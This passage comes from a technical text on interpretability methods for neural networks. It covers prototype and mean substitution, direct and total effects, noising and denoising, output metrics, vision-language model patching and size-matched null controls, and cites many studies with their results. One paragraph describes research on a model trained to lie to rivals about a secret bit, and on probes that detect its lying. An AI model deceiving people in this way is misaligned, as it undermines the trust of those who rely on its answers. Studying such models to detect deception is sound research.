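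*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) reports a test of this kind on LLaMA-30B. The model read that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then had to say which city each lives in, which requires keeping track of which country goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt hypothesised that the model tags each pair by adding one vector to the first name and another to the first country, and two different vectors to the second name and country. The model would then use these tags to match names with countries.

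Their classes were "first in the list" and "second in the list". They estimated the difference between the two class averages from 500 samples, separately for names and for countries, so that the effects of particular words would largely cancel. Then they added the difference for countries to the first country's vectors and subtracted it from the second country's, which should swap the tags. They did the same with the names. The table gives accuracy measured against the original text.

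| Vectors shifted | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Accuracy fell to nearly zero, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which is hard to explain as damage to the network. The last row is even harder to explain that way. Shifting both sets of vectors disturbs the network more than shifting one, yet it restores the right answers because the exchanged tags match again. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or above.

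The classes also differ in position, since the first pair always comes earlier in the text. In a partial test of this difference, changing the position information attached to the vectors barely affected the answers. The model was therefore not relying on the vectors' positions, although the tags may encode order. Feng and Steinhardt, who ran this test, also found a question-answering task on which the model used a different mechanism.

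A test with many possible answers makes a lucky hit less likely. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, used a small recurrent network that reads an English word one phoneme at a time, stores it in a state of 256 numbers, and then repeats it. There are 42 phonemes. They measured what each phoneme adds by subtracting the state before it from the state after it, and averaged these changes over the training words. To turn "ant" into "ast", they edited the stored state z:

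z′ = z + φ(p) ⊙ (x_new − x_old)

Here x_new and x_old are the averages for the new and old phonemes, ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element, and φ(p) is a learned adjustment for position p. An edit counted as a success only if the network produced exactly the intended word. The researchers' preferred version of φ shrinks and rotates the change at later positions. With fixed averages, it succeeded 62% of the time when the target was not a real word. Training the phoneme vectors along with φ raised this to 72%.

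This is good evidence that such edits can write a phoneme into the state, but weak evidence that the class averages are special. The network also has an input vector for each phoneme, which does not depend on the surrounding word. With both kinds of vector fixed, the input vectors worked as well as the averages (62.8% against 62.3%). The researchers had also trained φ to make the network produce the target words, so part of the success comes from that training.

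Momeni and colleagues' baseline shows why the choice of operation matters. It overwrote learned directions with values from another word, assuming that each position has its own set of directions. It succeeded 0% of the time when each set covered one position and 17% when each set covered two, as one would expect if different positions share directions. Some failures of the additive edits also came from what the network had learned about English. The success rate of these edits rose from 72% to 87% when the researchers excluded targets containing three-phoneme sequences that never occurred in the training words. A failed prediction can therefore understate how well the edit changed the intended phoneme.

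A predicted change in the output doesn't show that the network needs the vector. In *MURANO*, Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the Mary and John experiment in GPT-2 small. Swapping in a head's output from an altered prompt lowered the logit difference most for the three heads thought to copy the right name. Yet replacing the outputs of all three with their means changed the logit difference only from 3.484 to 3.520. The heads could change the answer, but the model did not need their input-specific information to reach it. This is the second pattern in the table above, and the swaps alone would not have revealed it.

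An intervention can also raise the probability of the predicted word as part of a general shift in the output. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) checks for this by measuring how much more the intervention changes the log-probability of correct words than of random words.

### Making false statements look true

The best-known experiment with class averages, in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), gave Meta's Llama 2 models simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". To find the relevant vectors, Marks and Tegmark first swapped in vectors from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Swapping the vectors at the statement's last word and full stop strongly affected whether the model continued with "TRUE" or "FALSE".

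They then computed the average vector for true statements and for false ones. Adding the difference to the vectors at the end of a false statement should make the model answer "TRUE", and subtracting it from a true statement should have the opposite effect. They tested this on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, although the averages came from other kinds of text. Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). For false statements, the effect is

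(D after adding − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. The measure for true statements works the same way in reverse.

| Source of the averages | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
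| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" statements | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The changes went in both directions, so a general push towards "TRUE" or "FALSE" cannot explain them. Makou and colleagues reproduced the 13B result for cities and their negations and got 0.88 and 0.98.

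Marks and Tegmark also tried directions found by logistic regression, a standard way of training a probe. For cities and their negations in the 13B model, these directions had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The comparison is somewhat uneven because they scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, it moved the average false statement to the average true one. This made the logistic regression shift the projection of the prototype difference onto the probe's direction, which can never be longer than the difference itself.

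The size of the shift also matters for interpreting the main result. In the reproduction, Makou and colleagues added the same vector at two positions in every layer from 8 to 14. The residual stream carries earlier additions forward, so by layer 14 the total shift could be several times the distance between the class averages. The experiment shows that the direction can control the answer, but not that a single shift from the false average to the true one would be enough to change it.

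The last row of the table uses averages from text that makes no factual claims, where the last word was either the model's most likely continuation or its 100th most likely. The difference between these averages should represent plausibility, yet it moved false statements 70% of the way to "TRUE" in the 13B model. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so the model may have been responding partly to plausibility. Negated Spanish statements, for which the correlation is −0.89, would help separate truth from plausibility.

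*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model might track truth if true statements tend to appear near other true statements in its training text, because knowing whether one is true then helps to predict what comes next. In a one-layer transformer trained on such data, true and false statements became linearly separable.

### A class average in a single head

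Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, overwrote one attention head at a time with a prototype, in a method they call RCM-Patch. They wanted to find heads that favour a preferred behaviour. In one task, a passage in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, for example by saying that Kering owns the football club Arsenal, and the preferred answer is the one in the passage. They averaged the head's output over runs with passage-supported answers and put this average, h̄, into the run under test. The effect is

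Δ = C(x, head set to h̄) − C(x)

where C(x) is the model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the competing one.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues warn that a positive effect shows only that the prototype supports the preferred answer more than the head's current output does. The head may not normally support that answer. Suppose a head contributes −3 to the score on some input, and its prototype would contribute −1. Overwriting the head's output with the prototype raises the score by 2, even though both lower the score. The effect is also 2 for a head that contributes +1 and has a prototype worth +3. The researchers use zeroing to measure what a head normally contributes, which has the limitations discussed earlier. They also caution against reading an RCM-Patch effect as a full account of what the head does.

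They used both measures to choose heads and then trained small adjustments to those heads. On the conflicting-passage task, Llama-3-8B gave the preferred answer 80.4% of the time when the heads were chosen with prototypes and 78.6% when they were chosen by zeroing. Qwen2.5-14B did so 72.8% of the time with prototypes and 83.5% with zeroing, and one of three random selections reached 74.9%. This is only indirect evidence about the prototypes, because training changed the heads after they were chosen. But it shows that a head's response to a class average is not always a good guide to where an intervention will work.

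RCM-Patch corresponds to only one of the three replacements described above. Without the other two, an effect could come from anything the source runs share that the run under test lacks.

### What else a class average carries

The example with likely text shows the main weakness of class averages, which is that a prototype contains everything its class has in common, including features that merely correlate with the label. Suppose a representation holds the class z and the text's length w, which is +1 for long texts and −1 for short ones. The network ignores z and computes the score s = 2w + u, where a positive score again means class A. If 90% of class A texts are long but only 10% of class B texts are, the class A prototype has w = +0.8 and the class B prototype has w = −0.8. The table shows the effect on a long class A text with u = 0.5.

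| Replacement | Score, length correlated with class | Score, length balanced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Own prototype | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Overall mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Other prototype | −1.1 | 0.5 |

In the middle column, the own-class replacement preserves the answer and the other class's prototype reverses it, so the network appears to use the class. If half the texts in each class are long, all three replacements have w = 0 and give the same score. The researcher can then see that the network uses the vector but not its class information.

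Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a real case of this with task averages like those of Todd and colleagues. They gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts that mixed pairs of opposites with translations into French, ending with the word "salty". They then added an average from prompts about opposites. When those prompts were in ordinary English, the average raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. When they were in French, it favoured the beginnings of French words instead. When they were multiple-choice, it raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in those prompts began with one. The averages therefore also carried the language or format of the prompts they came from.

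Some confounds cannot be detected from the inputs used to compute the averages. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which a model knows a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite answer to a rival. In prompts from an ally, the true value and the required answer always match, so those prompts alone can't distinguish the two. The paper tested probes rather than substitutions. In a model trained to lie to rivals, a probe fitted only to ally prompts almost perfectly reversed the truth on rival prompts. A probe fitted to both kinds of prompt got every ranking right, though it also had about twice as many examples.

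If two labels agree on every input, sorting by either one produces the same two groups and therefore the same two class averages. No experiment with those averages can show which label the network responds to. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge a similar problem, since they use uncontroversial statements and so cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

### Choosing the inputs for the averages

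*Matched pairs* reduce confounding by changing only the property of interest. In Jayabahu's game, a researcher could write each prompt twice, once with the secret bit set to 0 and once with it set to 1. The average difference within pairs equals the difference between the class prototypes, so anything identical in both prompts cancels. Editing a natural statement usually changes other things too. For example, replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes a statement about Canada true, but it also changes the city. Each city should therefore appear equally often in true and false statements.

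Pairing cannot remove a feature that follows from the property itself, as plausibility follows from truth in simple statements about cities. Separating the two requires inputs where they are related differently. Marks and Tegmark combined statements with their negations, which have the opposite correlation between truth and probability. This strengthened the effect for cities but weakened it for number comparisons in the 13B model, a result they could not explain. Broader averages may not always be better. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that most truth directions specific to one kind of question improved a model's answers, while a general direction made them worse.

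The classes should also have equal weight in the overall mean. If 90% of the inputs belong to class A, the mean of z in the original linear example is 0.8 instead of 0. Replacing z with 0.8 lowers the score of a class A input by 0.4 but raises the score of a class B input by 3.6, so the network seems to need z far more for class B than for class A. Averaging the two prototypes with equal weight avoids this. Within a class, long texts can dominate the average if every token counts equally. Zhang, Guo and colleagues therefore averaged over the tokens of each answer and then gave each source input equal weight.

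The inputs used for the averages should not include the inputs under test. If a prototype averages ten vectors and one comes from the test input, a tenth of the prototype is the original vector, which makes the own-class replacement look better than it should. Even with separate inputs, some random detail remains in the average. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs averaged.

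A random split of the data may not be enough if the same sentence templates appear on both sides, because the averages can still carry features of those templates. Marks and Tegmark avoided this by testing on a different topic. Feng and Steinhardt also took differences computed on one task and used them in another. In a task with three people and three countries, removing the original tags reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33). Putting in differences computed from the same task raised it to 0.88, and differences from sentences about coloured shapes raised it to 0.71. Random vectors left it at 0.31. The part of the difference that restored accuracy therefore cannot be specific to countries or to the wording of one task.

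## What is held fixed and which causal claim follows

The result of a substitution test depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. "The model uses R" can mean that replacing the representation R changes the answer when every later component is recomputed, when some of them keep their original values, or when the rest of the network has already been altered. Replacing the same R can change the answer in one of these experiments but not in another.

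### Total and direct effects

Suppose a later component B reads R, and both contribute to the score:

- R → score
- R → B → score

The *total effect* of replacing R is the change in the score when B is recomputed from the new value. The *direct effect* is the change when the experimenter freezes B at its value from the original run. In an example, R = z, B = 3z and the score is s = R + B + u, with z = 1 and u = 0.5, and the experimenter replaces R with its mean, 0.

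| Run | R | B | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | |
| R replaced, B recomputed | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −4 |
| R replaced, B frozen | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | −1 |

Three-quarters of the total effect passes through B. A researcher who measured only the direct effect would call R a minor contributor, even though everything B adds comes from R. If B were −z instead, the two contributions would cancel, so the total effect would be zero even though the direct effect would still be −1.

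An ordinary substitution test measures the total effect of the representation R on the output. Vig and colleagues called the same kind of quantity an indirect effect because they started from a change to the input and measured the part of its effect that reaches the output through R.

Freezing can also isolate a single connection, as in *path patching*, where the replacement reaches only one chosen later component. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend it for distinguishing two cases that ordinary swaps can confuse. Component A may affect the output only through component B, or A may affect the output directly while B boosts or cancels A's signal.

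*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used freezing to test whether four later attention heads passed on the effect of an earlier one. The study set the earlier head's output to zero, once with the four heads recomputing and once with them frozen. On the fifth of the data most affected by dust, freezing them reduced the damage by only 3.0%. Freezing four control heads increased the damage by 4.1%, so freezing itself has some effect. The four heads therefore carry little of the effect, which may instead pass through MLP layers, through many weaker heads or straight along the residual stream.

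At the other extreme, a researcher can replace so much that the result is guaranteed. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proves that replacing the whole state at a complete cut with the state from another input has exactly the same effect as switching to that input. A complete cut is a set of vectors that every path from the changed part of the input to the output must cross, such as the residual stream at every position after layer 10. Replacing all of these vectors makes the model give the other input's answer, and the same would happen at any other layer.

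### Necessity and sufficiency

Replacing R in a normal run tests whether the network needs R when everything else is intact. A researcher can test whether R is enough by starting from an altered run, such as one on a different prompt, and restoring R to its value from the normal run. Heimersheim and Nanda call these tests *noising* and *denoising*, and show with two small circuits that each can miss what the other finds.

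Suppose A and B are both 1 in a normal run and both 0 in an altered run. An AND network gives the right answer only if both are 1, and an OR network gives the right answer if at least one is 1.

| Test of A | AND network | OR network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run, A replaced with 0 | Wrong answer, so A is necessary | Right answer, so A seems unused |
| Altered run, A restored to 1 | Wrong answer, so A seems unused | Right answer, so A is sufficient |

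The same holds for B. A researcher who only replaced components would miss both A and B in the OR network, and one who only restored components would miss both in the AND network. In a transformer, an AND can arise when one head depends on information from an earlier head, and an OR can arise when a backup component can do the same job as another component.

Sufficiency is also weak evidence of where the network computed its output. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its value from the original run already reflects the information the head copied.

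The two tests can be written as differences. Let x be the original input and x′ the altered one:

- loss from replacing = M(x, A(x)) − M(x, A(x′))
- gain from restoring = M(x′, A(x)) − M(x′, A(x′))

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) subtract the gain from the loss and call the difference the *interaction* between the component and the rest of the network. The interaction is +1 in the AND network and −1 in the OR network. It is zero if the component's contribution simply adds to everything else, as in s = 2z + u.

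The gain from restoring a head in an altered run and the loss from replacing it in a normal run were measured for every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 Mary and John prompts with three-name prompts as the altered inputs. Restoring one head that copies the right name raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Replacing the same head lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest loss. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name were all in the top 26 when ranked by loss, but only one of them was when ranked by gain. A three-name prompt has no repeated name for the other heads to use, so restoring one of the nine by itself does little.

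The choice of altered prompt affects how much the two tests disagree. When the altered prompt only swapped the two names, the tests' rankings correlated at 0.919. With three-name prompts the correlation was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also swapped whole groups of heads. Swapping the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but swapping all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Swapping the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already altered. Whether those 118 heads help the model find the right name therefore depends on whether the circuit is intact.

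Averages can be used to test whether R is necessary, by mean-ablating R, or whether a circuit is sufficient, as in the circuit tests described earlier.

### How the output measure changes the verdict

Researchers can score the output by the logit difference, the probability of the right answer, or accuracy. Suppose only two answers are possible and a replacement lowers the logit difference by 2.

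| Logit difference | Probability of the right answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 → 4 | 99.8% → 98.2% | Stays right |
| 1 → −1 | 73% → 27% | Becomes wrong |

The logit difference changes by the same amount in both rows. The probability barely moves in one and falls by 46 points in the other, while accuracy changes only when the answer goes from right to wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference when searching for components, because each component adds to the residual stream and so tends to shift the logits by a certain amount, whatever the starting point. Accuracy is useful for testing whether the model can still do the task.

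Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, show how far the measures can diverge. In three sizes of the Pythia language model, they took the head that contributed most to preferring the right name over the repeated one and replaced its output with the average of that output over the prompts and positions of each sentence template.

| Model | Fall in logit difference | Accuracy after replacement |
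|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 2.66 | 0.78 |
| Pythia 410M | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Pythia 1B | 1.59 | 0.99 |

The head in the largest model contributes a good deal to the logit difference but has little effect on accuracy, because the model has enough of a margin to get the answer right without it.

The logit difference can rise because the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the right answer's logit doesn't rise. This is a particular problem when restoring components, because an altered run usually favours the wrong answer. Any intervention that damages the model indiscriminately will then lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial recovery.

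Dahiya and Blondin guarded against this with a stricter measure. Early in training, Pythia models prefer the repeated name. Replacing a chosen set of heads with their means over prompts without a repeated name improved the logit difference in all four models tested, by between 0.18 and 0.80. The stricter measure also required the right name to gain on a third name that was not in the prompt, and on this measure the improvement was clearly above zero in only two of the four models. The heads therefore favoured the repeated name over the right one in every model, but there is weaker evidence that removing their contribution helps the right name against other names.

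### Replacing the image and keeping the text

A *vision-language model* turns a picture into vectors, which a language model processes together with a written question. Replacing the picture's vectors while keeping the question fixed shows what the picture contributes given that question.

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, used this design to find out why such models misread charts. They showed three models scatter plots with 1 to 16 points and asked, for example, for the coordinates of the red star. They ran two plots through a model with the same prompt, then replaced vectors in the vision encoder, the part that processes the picture, during one run. The replacements were vectors from the other run, not averages. A swap succeeded if the model gave the answer for the plot the new vectors came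 from.

At the encoder's first layer, swapping only the vectors at the data points succeeded every time. This is unsurprising because no attention has taken place yet, so the swap amounts to editing the picture. In deeper layers, swaps at the data points succeeded less often, and swapping the whole layer worked better than swapping only the vectors at the data points or only those elsewhere. The information had spread to other positions, so a failed swap at the data points did not mean that the model did not use the vectors there.

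Probes recovered the coordinates from all three vision encoders with 100% accuracy. But LLaMA-3.2's accuracy at listing the coordinates fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on more crowded ones. Adding the correct coordinates to the text substantially improved two of the models' answers on the basic tasks. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is passing information from the vision encoder to the language model. This comparison may overstate the gap, however, because each coloured shape had its own probe. The researchers had therefore already picked out the right object, which the model has to do for itself.

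In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B about diagrams of nodes and arrows. They replaced the vectors from which probes could best decode the answer with the mean of those vectors over the dataset. Accuracy fell for some properties. For arrow direction, however, accuracy was only 53.9% before the replacement, and guessing would give 50%. It had almost no room to fall, so the test could not show whether the model was using that information.

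The question text, which is held fixed, can be enough to answer a question about a picture. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean-language benchmark, examined 60 picture questions that GPT-5-Mini answered correctly from the text alone. Some questions stated most of the relevant facts in words or symbols. Others could be answered from general knowledge of the subject or from the form of the answer options. This is another example of the OR case, in which replacing the image vectors may leave the answer unchanged even if the model normally reads the picture.

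Running a model without the picture shows how well it can answer from the text alone. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), adding the picture raised average accuracy by 16 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model. The result without a picture also depends on how the prompt is worded. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that GPT-5.1, given no picture, did better when the question gave no hint that one was missing than when the prompt said so and asked for a guess.

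Removing a picture also has a different effect from supplying the wrong one. *EngIntervene* (2026) tested five models on engineering questions with no picture and with a picture from another question. The models scored 4 to 20 points lower with the wrong picture than with none. This is spoofing at the input level, and swapping image vectors carries the same risk.

Vectors at the text positions can carry information about the picture even when the wording is fixed. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) swapped two legend entries in bar charts. In the language model's early layers, restoring the original vectors at the legend's image positions brought back the model's preference for the original answer. By the middle layers, this worked less well, but restoring the vectors at the words that named the data series in the question had begun to work.

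Niu and colleagues tested whether the legend information had travelled through those words. They restored the legend vectors early in the network, then reset the vectors at the words to their altered values in a deeper layer. This reset weakened the effect of the restored legend much more than resets at control positions did. Replacing only the image vectors in a middle layer would therefore leave some of the legend's information in place.

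*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports a different result for questions where the image conflicted with the answer a model would otherwise give. Swapping the vectors at every position changed 60% to 84% of the outputs, but swapping only those at text positions changed at most 2%. Researchers therefore have to check which positions hold the image's information for each task and layer.

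### A quantity that is present but not read

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, combined several of these tests on a task with a known formula. They trained small transformers to extract a digit from a number N written in base B. The digit's position is D, counting from 0 on the right, and the answer is

y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 255 and B = 16, the answer is 15 when D is 0 or 1, and 0 when D is 2. Three 10-layer networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B not seen in training.

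The formula suggests that a network might compute B^D first, then N/B^D, then round down and take the remainder. Probes supported this idea. Their scores are R² values, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Quantity | Where probes did best | R² | R² from N, B and D alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | Position of D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N/B^D | Position of D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
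| ⌊N/B^D⌋ | Position of D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | Output, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The last column comes from a linear model that predicted each quantity directly from the three input numbers. It did much worse, so the quantities were easier to recover from the networks' vectors than from the inputs. But probes could also recover the intermediate quantities to a substantial degree from networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as after training. Some of what the probes found therefore did not come from learning the task.

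Darade and Thorat then tested the attention from the positions that produce the answer to the position of D. Blocking it in every layer cut accuracy to 32.06%, so the networks did rely on it. Early layers mattered most, since accuracy was still 99.75% with layers 4 to 9 blocked and 91.04% with layers 2 to 9 blocked, but fell to 35.06% when layer 1 was blocked too. Layer 1 reads the vector that layer 0 produced, which comes before the point where N/B^D is easiest to decode. The answer positions could still be reading N/B^D, because probes could already decode it quite well in earlier layers.

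An attention head reads a position through a *key*, which determines how much weight the position gets, and a *value*, which determines what information the head takes from it. To find out what the route carried, Darade and Thorat replaced, in every layer, the keys and values that the output positions read from the position of D with those from another prompt. They left the original vector at that position unchanged, so the swap affected only what the output positions read from it. The other prompt differed in only one of the three numbers and always had a different answer.

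| Number that differed | Gave the original answer | Gave the other prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

If the output positions had been reading N/B^D, changing N or B should have changed the answer. The same test rules out B^D, because it depends on B. The route carried the value of D and nothing else that affected the answer. When Darade and Thorat swapped layer 1 alone, with prompts that differed in D, the networks gave the other prompt's answer 67.63% of the time, so that layer carried much but not all of this information.

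N and B must have reached the output by another route. A search found that about a fifth of the attention connections were enough to preserve 93.40% accuracy. Within those connections, N, B and D travelled to the output positions by mostly separate routes and were combined late.

Darade and Thorat leave open whether the networks compute N/B^D at all. They did not work out how the output positions combine the three numbers, and the division could happen there. To explain why probes could decode N/B^D at the position of D, they point out that a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at the output may produce similar quantities at other positions, where the network does not use them.

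Removing information would not have been enough to support this conclusion. Blocking the route showed that the output depended on information from the position of D, but accuracy could have fallen in the same way if that information had been B^D or N/B^D. Geiger and colleagues point out that removing a concept can show that a model uses it, but not how. In their formal description, such an experiment has a variable for whether the researcher removed the concept, but none for the values the concept can take. Darade and Thorat's swaps were more informative because they gave D a specific new value, for which the formula predicts a specific answer.

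## Controls that separate lost content from mere disturbance

When a substitution makes a network perform worse, the network may have lost information it needed, or the new vector may only have disturbed the network. Some places in a network are so fragile that almost any large change there hurts the output, whatever the original vector contained. Spoofing, described earlier, is one way this can happen. To tell lost content from disturbance, a researcher can make a second change of the same size in the same place, but unrelated to the content under test, and compare the damage.

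### A disturbance of the same size

Tahmina Kousar and Tehseen Zia built such a control in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is an image classifier with attention blocks, as in a transformer, and Mamba blocks, which read the image patch by patch while updating a running summary. Kousar and Zia wanted to know what each kind of block contributes.

Let x be a block's output and x̄ its mean over 256 reference images. Replacing x with x̄ has the same effect as adding the difference

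Δ = x̄ − x

to the block's output. The control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order. If Δ is (3, −1, 0, 2), for example, the control might add (0, 2, 3, −1). Both vectors have the same length, √14, but they point in different directions. Kousar and Zia used ten random orders per block and kept each order fixed across all images and patches. A second control leaves the numbers in place and flips the signs of about half of them. It is a weaker control, because the other half still match the real change.

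The *content effect* of a block is

C = accuracy with the control − accuracy with the mean

in percentage points. If C is positive, the mean replacement did more harm than a shuffled change of the same size, so the direction of the removed signal mattered. If C is zero, the shuffled change did just as much harm.

Kousar and Zia tested on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In MambaVision-T, the smallest of three versions, they studied six Mamba blocks and six attention blocks. Replacing a single block's output with its mean lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 points from a baseline of 82.19%. The content effect averaged −0.016 points over the 12 blocks, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. The sign-flip control gave −0.005.

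Ablating one block lowered performance by 1.13 points, but shuffled changes at the same place lowered it by 1.29 points on average. Without this control, the block would have ranked as the most important in the network. It received the largest change relative to the residual stream, and it sits among the attention blocks, where the stream is especially fragile. At another attention block, a change of about 0.19 times the length of the stream lowered performance by 0.58 points, while a change of similar relative size at a Mamba block lowered it by only 0.08. The Mamba blocks come before the attention blocks in each stage of the network, so the fragility could come from either the type of block or its depth.

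Kousar and Zia also tested two image classifiers that use only attention, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, because a control that always matched the real damage could not separate lost content from disturbance. The figures below are in percentage points, except in the last column.

| Network | Average damage from one block | Largest excess of mean over control | Largest excess of control over mean | Content share |
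|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 4.22 | 8.75 | 0.91 |

The control can therefore detect content. In one DeiT-Small layer, the mean replacement cost 9.66 points and the shuffled changes only 5.44.

The comparison between networks needs care, as Kousar and Zia point out, because a block whose replacement costs 0.1 points can't have a content effect much above 0.1. They therefore also calculated a *content share*,

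R = √(Σ C² / Σ d²)

where d is the damage from replacing a block with its mean and the sums run over blocks, after a correction for sampling noise. By this measure MambaVision-T is close to Swin-T, and the middle-sized MambaVision-S is higher than both at 0.42. Single blocks in MambaVision do unusually little damage when replaced, but the content-specific part of that damage is not unusually small.

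DeiT-Small's share of 0.91 is misleading because R squares C, so it also counts cases where the control did more harm than the mean replacement. In the first layer, shuffled changes caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the mean replacement. Without that layer, the share would be about 0.46. Shuffling can put large values into positions that normally hold small ones, which may disturb the network more than the mean replacement does, even though the two changes have the same length.

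One shuffle is also not enough to estimate the content effect. In the first block of Swin-T, the apparent effect was +1.65 points with one random order but only +0.32 with ten. The estimate also depends on the reference set used to compute the means. When Kousar and Zia tested MambaVision-T on larger images, the average content effect was +0.23 points with means recomputed at the new size and about zero with the old means.

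### Removing whole groups of blocks

The loss of accuracy was larger when Kousar and Zia replaced the outputs of all the blocks of one type at once. Across the three sizes of MambaVision, it was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from the single replacements. The table shows the losses for MambaVision-T in percentage points.

| Blocks changed | Mean | Control with separate shuffles | Control with shared shuffles |
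|---|---|---|---|
| All six Mamba blocks | 3.90 | 1.27 | 1.80 |
| All six attention blocks | 20.58 | 4.22 | 7.81 |

If several blocks' changes point in similar directions, they add up in the residual stream. Shuffling each block separately destroys this alignment, which can make the control too mild. A shared shuffle uses the same order for all blocks in a stage, which preserves the alignment. It does more damage than separate shuffles, but still far less than the real replacement. The content effect against this stricter control was 2.10 points for the Mamba blocks and 12.77 for the attention blocks.

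The content of these blocks therefore matters a lot, even though the tests on single blocks barely detected it. The results for pairs were more mixed. Kousar and Zia took the four pairs of attention blocks for which the effect of joint removal most exceeded the sum of the separate effects. When they repeated the test with shared shuffles, the shuffles reproduced most of the excess. Mean replacement did clearly more damage than shuffling for only one pair, by 0.84 points.

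### Random directions and shuffled labels

When a test changes only a few directions of a vector, the obvious control is to change the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues used this control for their removal method, which trains a series of classifiers to detect a property and deletes the directions each one relies on. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment on BERT. They compared the original method with one that deletes a single direction for each label, the difference between that label's average vector and the average of the rest. The property was each word's grammatical relation to other words, which has 41 possible labels. Before any change, BERT predicted words with 94.12% accuracy.

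| Method | Directions deleted | Accuracy after deleting the property | Accuracy after deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated classifiers | 779 | 8.74% | 4.67% |
| Class averages | 41 | 79.49% | 93.98% |

Deleting random directions did even more harm than the deletion that cut accuracy to 8.74%, so that fall is no evidence that BERT needs grammatical relations. The smaller fall to 79.49% is much better evidence. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model after the deletion based on class averages, accuracy rose to 96.75%, which suggests that the missing labels caused the loss. This is higher than the original accuracy, so the labels may also have added information that the model had not computed itself.

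Results from a control that keeps only a few random directions of the representation can depend on which directions are chosen. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) used this control on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. With as few as three random directions kept, accuracy could match the original model's or fall far below it, so a researcher who tries only one random set could reach the wrong conclusion.

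A control that deletes the same number of random directions can still make a much smaller change. Deleting a direction v of length 1 from a vector h subtracts ⟨h, v⟩v, where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how much of h lies along v. The change is large if h has a large component along v, but it is small for most random directions. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a control that corrects for this when deleting features from a language model. It deletes randomly chosen features until their combined contribution has about the same length as that of the features under test.

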